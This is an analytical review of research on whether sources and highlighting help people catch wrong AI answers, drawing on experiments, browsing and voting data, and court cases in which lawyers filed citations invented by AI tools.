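Highlighting therefore made people check more often, and mainly when they needed to, as a user who had learned the model's pattern of errors would.

The experiment made checking unusually useful, though. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first question of the difficult task. A wrong number usually appeared in red, and asking again usually produced the right one. An ordinary chatbot would not highlight a confident error in red, and might repeat it when asked again. Even so, more than 40% of people with highlighting chose the wrong car.

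The choice of what to highlight also matters. Spatharioti and colleagues describe an earlier study of programmers by Vasconcelos and others, in which highlighting the code people were most likely to need to edit worked better than highlighting the code to which the model had assigned the lowest probability.

Li and Aral also tested highlighting, using orange for statements with conflicting or no evidence online and green for statements with support. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points overall, and by more when people saw only orange. Participants with highlighting also spent about five seconds less on each answer. They may have treated the colours as a judgement on the answer, since they had nothing to decide and no way to ask again. In the car experiment, by contrast, people could act on the warning, and their ratings of the tool's reliability hardly changed.

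Some errors are visible in the answer itself. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted the answer they accompanied. One put Brazil's population at 213 million of the continent's 430 million, but described this as more than two-thirds. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted the answer and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, though, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, using software to highlight contradictions and placing sources above the explanation so that people notice the sources first.

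### Linking each claim to its evidence

Checking a source takes effort partly because a link leads to a whole document, and the reader has to find the one sentence they need. In the PaperTrail study, Martin-Boyle and colleagues tried to remove this step for researchers who ask a model about scientific papers. Their software splits both the model's answer and the papers into separate claims. When the user clicks a claim in the answer, the software shows the matching claim from a paper beside it, with its evidence. It also lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out.

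The list of omissions shows readers what an answer leaves out, which links can't do. A link beside each sentence wouldn't have helped the event planners studied by Colombatto and colleagues notice the steps missing from the AI's advice, because the links would only have led to sources for what the advice included.

In the study, 26 researchers edited two texts written by a model, one with PaperTrail and one with an interface that linked sentences to passages in the papers. The researchers trusted the model less with PaperTrail but didn't edit the text more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that the extra caution didn't change people's behaviour because time was limited and editing took effort. Participants liked the idea of the detailed breakdown but found that it cluttered the screen. Answers also took about 90 seconds to arrive.

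The measure of reliance may have missed some changes in behaviour. The researchers counted how many characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's text into the edited version, and adjusted for length. Suppose a text of 1,000 characters gives Erik's notice period as 30 days. Correcting it to 60 changes one character, or 0.1% of the text. Someone who rewrites two sentences for style but leaves the error might change 15%, and would be counted as relying less on the model than the person who corrected the error. Counting how many planted errors people removed would be a better test.

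The matching can also go wrong, because another language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) extracts the claims and pairs them with passages. If the model pairs a claim with a passage that doesn't support it, the display falsely reassures the reader. She can still read the passage, but the system is useful only if she doesn't have to read every one.

According to Martin-Boyle and colleagues, earlier work on reducing over-reliance found that a simple disclaimer that stays on the screen can be effective. Marking uncertain words and withholding the direct answer also reduced over-reliance, but they often slowed people down and didn't reliably help them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A warning that makes people reject everything lowers over-reliance but also raises under-reliance. Sources did better in the experiment with Theta, where they led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong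 ones.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Mostly accurate sources | Agreement with wrong answers | Fell by 6 to 10 points |
| Ding and colleagues | Valid and random citations | Trust rating | Rose with citations |
| Li and Aral | Links, sometimes one of them faulty | Trust rating | Rose slightly |
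| Spatharioti and colleagues | Highlighting of uncertain numbers | Choice of the right car | Right choices doubled on the hard task |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Claim-by-claim evidence instead of ordinary source links | Trust rating and amount of editing | Trust fell, editing stayed the same |

The experiments on sources mostly measured different things, which is why their results seem to disagree. Trust ratings rose when answers had sources, while people accepted fewer errors in the one experiment that measured this. In the experiment with Theta, sources made people more confident on average but also led some of them to reject wrong answers. A company that tests its citations only by asking users how much they trust the answers can't tell whether the citations help people catch errors.

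Source quality explains another part of the difference. Theta's sources usually contained the right answer, so people who read them could find it. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, web pages conflicted, and people who opened more of them did no better. None of these experiments measured how often people accept a wrong answer when every source supports it. Such cases could become a larger share of errors as retrieval reduces the number of answers that models make up.

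The time and effort needed to check an answer also matter. In the experiment with Theta, people who opened a link spent about one minute longer on the question and were right 60% of the time, compared with 49% for people who left the links closed. Even if opening the link caused the whole difference, they spent more than nine minutes for each additional right answer. The researchers paid everybody the same amount whatever they answered, so leaving the links closed was a reasonable choice. In the car experiment, people who saw highlighting knew which number to check and needed only one more question to do it, and about half of them asked.

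This suggests that designers can do more by making sources easier to check than by adding more links. If the answer quoted the relevant sentence and gave its date, Erik could see that his page predates the new law without opening it. But PaperTrail shows that putting evidence beside the answer isn't always enough, since reading several cards for each answer also takes effort.

### Sources for new and experienced users

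None of these experiments randomly varied both sources and system familiarity. Li and Aral came closest, because they randomised the links and asked participants how often they used generative AI. Frequent users trusted the AI's answers more than other participants did. Li and Aral report in their results that frequency of use didn't significantly change the effect of links on trust, but they write in their closing discussion that links had more influence on people with less experience. Their reported analysis supports the first statement. Even a clear difference between frequent and infrequent users could be explained by self-selection rather than familiarity.

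Two studies also provide a little evidence about what happens within a session. Li and Aral found that people with links spent more time than the other groups on the first three answers, but this difference later shrank, as did their extra clicks. Ding and colleagues expected people to check citations less as they went through their ten questions, but found no clear trend. Someone who opens fewer links late in a session may be tired or eager to finish, and we can't infer much from either result about what people do after months of use.

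A proper test would randomly assign new users to use the same model for either a few days or several months, then show them the same wrong answers with and without sources. The invented figures below show one possible outcome.

| Wrong answers accepted | After a few days | After several months |
|---|---|---|
| Without sources | 50% | 60% |
| With sources | 40% | 58% |

Sources could, for example, prevent 10 errors in 100 among new users but only 2 among experienced ones, who have stopped opening them. This would happen if references help people check answers, as OpenAI's plugins post says, and people check less as they grow comfortable with a model, as its GPT-4 system card says. A company that tested its sources only on new users would then overestimate how well the sources protect its regular users. Sources could instead help experienced users more, if months of use teach people which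 links are worth opening.

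## Source checking and failures in real use

Browsing records show how often people open sources in ordinary use, which the experiments couldn't establish. Court files show cases where people accepted wrong answers, but only if someone later caught the error.

### Clicks on Google's AI summaries

Google puts an AI-written summary, with links to its sources, above the results of some searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzes browsing records from 900 US adults who had agreed to let an app track the pages they visited. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 (18%) produced a summary.

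| What people did next | Summary on the page | No summary |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

People therefore opened a summary's sources far less often than participants in the experiment with Theta opened links (26% of answers).

Pew had to reconstruct what people had seen in March by running the same searches again in April, so some people may have seen a different summary, or none. It also collected at most three source links per summary, so it would have missed a click on a fourth. The true click rate could be somewhat above 1%, but Pew probably didn't miss most of the clicks.

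Summaries may discourage people from opening ordinary results, but the difference between 8% and 15% could also come from the kinds of searches that produce summaries. Only 8% of searches with one or two words produced one, compared with 53% of searches with ten words or more. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants its website and will click on it, while someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may not need a website.

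### What a missing click can mean

In about two-thirds of all the Google searches, with or without a summary, the person went to another Google page or left without opening a result.

People have good reasons not to open a source. The question may be too trivial to check. An accountant who looks up a tax rate she half remembers may recognise the right figure when she sees it. Others may check the summary by opening an ordinary search result. Accepting a correct summary isn't over-reliance, and Pew didn't grade the summaries, so its records can't show how often people over-relied on them.

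The click rate limits how many errors people can catch by opening sources. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 summaries are wrong, and people open a source for ten. If they click mainly when something looks odd, all ten clicks might be on wrong summaries, but they still wouldn't open a source for the other 40. If they click regardless of accuracy, an average of only 0.5 of the ten clicks will be on wrong summaries. The participants studied by Yazan and colleagues opened web pages about equally often for right and wrong answers, which makes it more plausible that people click regardless of accuracy.

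In that case, even a small credibility effect would outweigh the benefit of opening sources. If people open sources for 1% of wrong answers, the formula for the two effects implies that sources reduce over-reliance only if opening them lowers acceptance more than 99 times as much as their mere presence raises it. Opening a source can lower acceptance by at most 100 percentage points, so sources increase over-reliance overall if unopened links raise acceptance of errors by even slightly more than one point. If all the clicks in the example were on wrong summaries, people would open sources for 20% of them, and the ratio would only have to exceed four.

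Pew's figures also don't separate people who had seen hundreds of AI summaries from people who had seen a few, so they don't show whether clicking declines with experience.

### Votes for answers with more citations

People who choose between AI products also influence how developers use citations. Users of a website built at the University of California, Berkeley, put their own questions to two unnamed models with web search and voted for the answer they preferred. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 12,652 of these votes, collected over seven weeks in spring 2025.

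They used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of estimating strength from pairwise contests. The chance that answer A beats answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + βx))),

where s_A and s_B are the general strengths of the two models, x is the difference between the answers on some feature, such as the number of citations, and β is how much that feature counts. The researchers normalised the differences to make the features comparable. For two models of equal strength, the coefficients translate into the following chances of winning.

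| One unit more of | β | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Sources cited | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims with a citation that supports them | 0.29 | 57% |
| Claims with an irrelevant citation | 0.27 | 57% |

Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as many votes as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with votes. These comparisons cover about 800 conversations, in which a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim.

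The users may not have been accepting errors, because a claim can be true even if the linked page is irrelevant, and some of these claims were inferences that went slightly beyond the source. Answers with many citations may also have been longer or more thorough. Miroyan and colleagues describe their results as correlations, so adding irrelevant links to an answer wouldn't necessarily win it more votes.

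But these votes give developers little reason to remove irrelevant citations. Four of the five citations Erik's chatbot gave supported their claims, so its citation precision was 80%. If its developer added five links to pages about rent that didn't support the claims beside them, precision would fall to 40%. A developer who judged the two versions only by votes like these might well keep the worse one.

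Users also vote for other qualities. The three models with the highest win rates were all reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. These models cited fewer sources than similar models without this step, apparently because they filtered out irrelevant pages. In a separate test with hidden citations, users preferred a model with web search to the same model without it on factual questions (p = 0.012). So search seems to improve answers in ways that users notice even when they can't see the sources.

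### A case without retrieval

The best-known court case involving invented citations is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, with invented quotations.

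When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the plaintiff's lawyers at first defended them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Getting the text of a case from the model that cited it doesn't verify the case, because the model can invent the text as well as the name. In June 2023 the judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

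The limited subscription suggests that checking was unusually inconvenient for these lawyers, so they would have been less likely to do it even if they were wary of ChatGPT. The case is clear evidence of over-reliance, but Charlotin's entry doesn't record how much they had used ChatGPT before and gives no reason to blame long use.

Commentators hoped the publicity would make other lawyers more careful. Willison (2025), a technology blogger, recalls thinking the story would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes, which he now calls naive. Cases kept appearing, but this doesn't prove that the warning failed. If ten times as many lawyers use AI and each is half as likely to file an invented case, the number of cases will still rise fivefold.

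### Lacey v. State Farm

The lawyers in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025), a federal insurance coverage dispute in California, had much better tools. A partner at Ellis George outlined a brief using CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, two AI products for lawyers, and Gemini, Google's general model. He sent the outline to K&L Gates, a much larger firm working on the same case, without mentioning that he had used AI.

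The lawyers later described under oath who had checked what.

| Lawyer | Used AI for the brief? | What he checked before filing |
|---|---|---|
| Partner, Ellis George | Yes | None of the outline's citations |
| Associate, K&L Gates | No | Only the cases he had found himself |
| Partner, K&L Gates | No | The argument and examples, not each citation |

The K&L Gates associate, who wrote the draft, believed Ellis George had already checked the outline. The Ellis George partner assumed that whoever wrote the brief would check it, and the K&L Gates partner assumed someone would check it before filing.

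About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the cited cases didn't exist, and several quotations were false. The special master, a retired judge appointed to handle a dispute over documents, found the arguments persuasive enough to look up the cases. He emailed the lawyers about two citations he couldn't verify. They replaced those two within hours and refiled the brief with about half a dozen other AI errors still in it.

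He struck the briefs, refused the plaintiff's requests about the documents and ordered the firms to pay $31,100, of which $26,100 was for his own fees and $5,000 was towards the other side's costs. He didn't penalise any lawyer individually.

It isn't clear which product made the mistakes. The Ellis George partner said that one of the tools might have given him false information or that he might have copied something wrongly. Gemini could have invented the decisions, so the case isn't proof that a legal research tool with retrieval did. Access to legal research products also didn't ensure that anyone opened the cases.

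The lawyers' knowledge of the subject may have helped less than one would expect. In a later review, they found that several false citations accompanied correct statements of law. The brief cited an invented case, *Booth v. Allstate*, for a principle that other courts do recognise. An insurance lawyer could read that sentence and find nothing wrong with it, because only the source was false. An expert reading a mammogram, by contrast, can compare the AI's rating with the image.

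The sworn statements contain more about familiarity than most records of this kind. The Ellis George partner had "recently been exposed" to CoCounsel at a training session, so he was fairly new to at least one of the tools. He had also read the California bar's guidance on AI and knew he had to check its output. The K&L Gates associate had never used AI for legal work. His firm blocked its lawyers from using such tools without specific training, but that didn't protect him from AI output that reached him as a colleague's notes. He had previously worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards, so his error came from familiarity with the people rather than with the model.

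An article in the magazine *Reason*, collected by the AI Incident Database, describes both firms as having excellent reputations and the error as uncharacteristic. That is the writer's general judgement of the firms, and the court record doesn't show how often their lawyers had skipped citation checks before.

### Cases from 2026

In *United States v. Farris*, which a federal appeals court decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel. According to Vaquill, a company that sells access to legal data, the court wrote that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

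UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites Farris as an example of a retrieval-based research system making things up, alongside the error rates that Magesh and colleagues measured. Because of the lawyer's admission, it is clearer which tool was used in Farris than in Lacey, but not at which step the tool failed. Vaquill doesn't say how experienced the lawyer was with CoCounsel, so Farris is better evidence about retrieval than about familiarity.

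Mistakes also get past people whose job is to check other people's citations. *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Dechert, describes a federal judge's order in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, a challenge to Mississippi restrictions on teaching about diversity. The order cited a decision that didn't exist and included invented passages of legislation and statements by fictitious people. The judge's office acknowledged that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool and said the draft should never have gone on the court's docket.

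In October 2026 an appeals court vacated the preliminary injunction and ordered the case reassigned to another judge. The lower court called the errors clerical and said they hadn't affected its reasoning, but the appeals court suspected the lower court of manipulating the law to suit a policy agenda. If the appeals court was right, careless trust in a model was only part of the problem. Dechert doesn't say how much the clerk or the judge had used AI.

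### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), an interview with Charlotin published on 23 November 2026, gives the total as 2,334 cases worldwide.

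The number of cases per quarter seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) also reports declines in the second and third quarters. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. Vaquill put the total at 2,184 on 10 October, so it grew by 150 in about six weeks. If Robert's figures all come from the same day, only 117 cases were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries were older decisions. The third-quarter figure could still rise, though it would take another 59 cases to reach the second-quarter level.

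The mix of errors may also be changing. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* summarises an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Misdescriptions are harder to spot than invented cases. If better models make fewer obvious errors but just as many subtle ones, courts will catch a smaller share, and the number of recorded errors will fall faster than the actual number.

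Most of the people in the database aren't lawyers. Vaquill counted 1,492 US entries on 12 October 2026, including 885 for people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. People without a lawyer may not know enough law to notice an error, and may not subscribe to a research service, so their filings differ a great deal from the brief in Lacey.

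The database is a poor basis for comparing tools. Courts named the tool in only 117 of the 587 entries involving lawyers. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may appear more often because it makes more errors, because more lawyers use it, or because lawyers are more willing to leave its output unchecked until a judge complains. Nobody can calculate a tool's failure rate without knowing how many filings it contributed to.

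### What the cases leave out

Charlotin himself thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered. He may well be right, because AI use is common in legal work. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms over the summer said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But there is no count of the filings in which someone used AI and every citation was right. If lawyers and other litigants worldwide filed 100,000 AI-assisted documents in the third quarter of 2026, the 376 cases would be about 0.4% of them, or about 0.04% if they filed a million. Errors that nobody noticed would raise either figure.

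Totals also depend on the rules for including cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts suspected as well as confirmed cases. Charlotin's database includes warnings, so an entry doesn't necessarily mean that someone was punished.

The lack of data on filings without invented citations matters especially when judging the effect of familiarity. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 AI-assisted filings, 9,000 are by daily users of AI and 1,000 are by newcomers. Courts find invented citations in 70 of the daily users' filings and 30 of the newcomers'. The daily users fail in only 0.8% of their filings, compared with 3% for the newcomers, but they account for 70% of the failures. Someone who read only the court decisions might therefore wrongly conclude that experience makes lawyers careless.

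The lawyers' explanations also need caution, because lawyers give them while facing possible punishment by a court. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, another 2026 case that Vaquill describes, the court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. Lawyers who know this have a reason to admit a mistake and apologise, but also to present it as an isolated one.

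In its Lacey submission, Ellis George offered as a mitigating factor that its partner had used tools designed for legal professionals. It didn't mention Gemini there, although the partner had named it in his sworn statement. The two firms also told the special master that nothing similar had happened in any other matter these lawyers had handled. They may have sincerely believed that, but they couldn't know it unless someone had checked the citations in those other matters.

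A random sample of filings would avoid much of this problem. Researchers could check every citation in the sample and, before sharing the results, ask each lawyer about her use of AI and what checking she did. They could then compare error rates between new and experienced users, including the many whose filings contained no errors.
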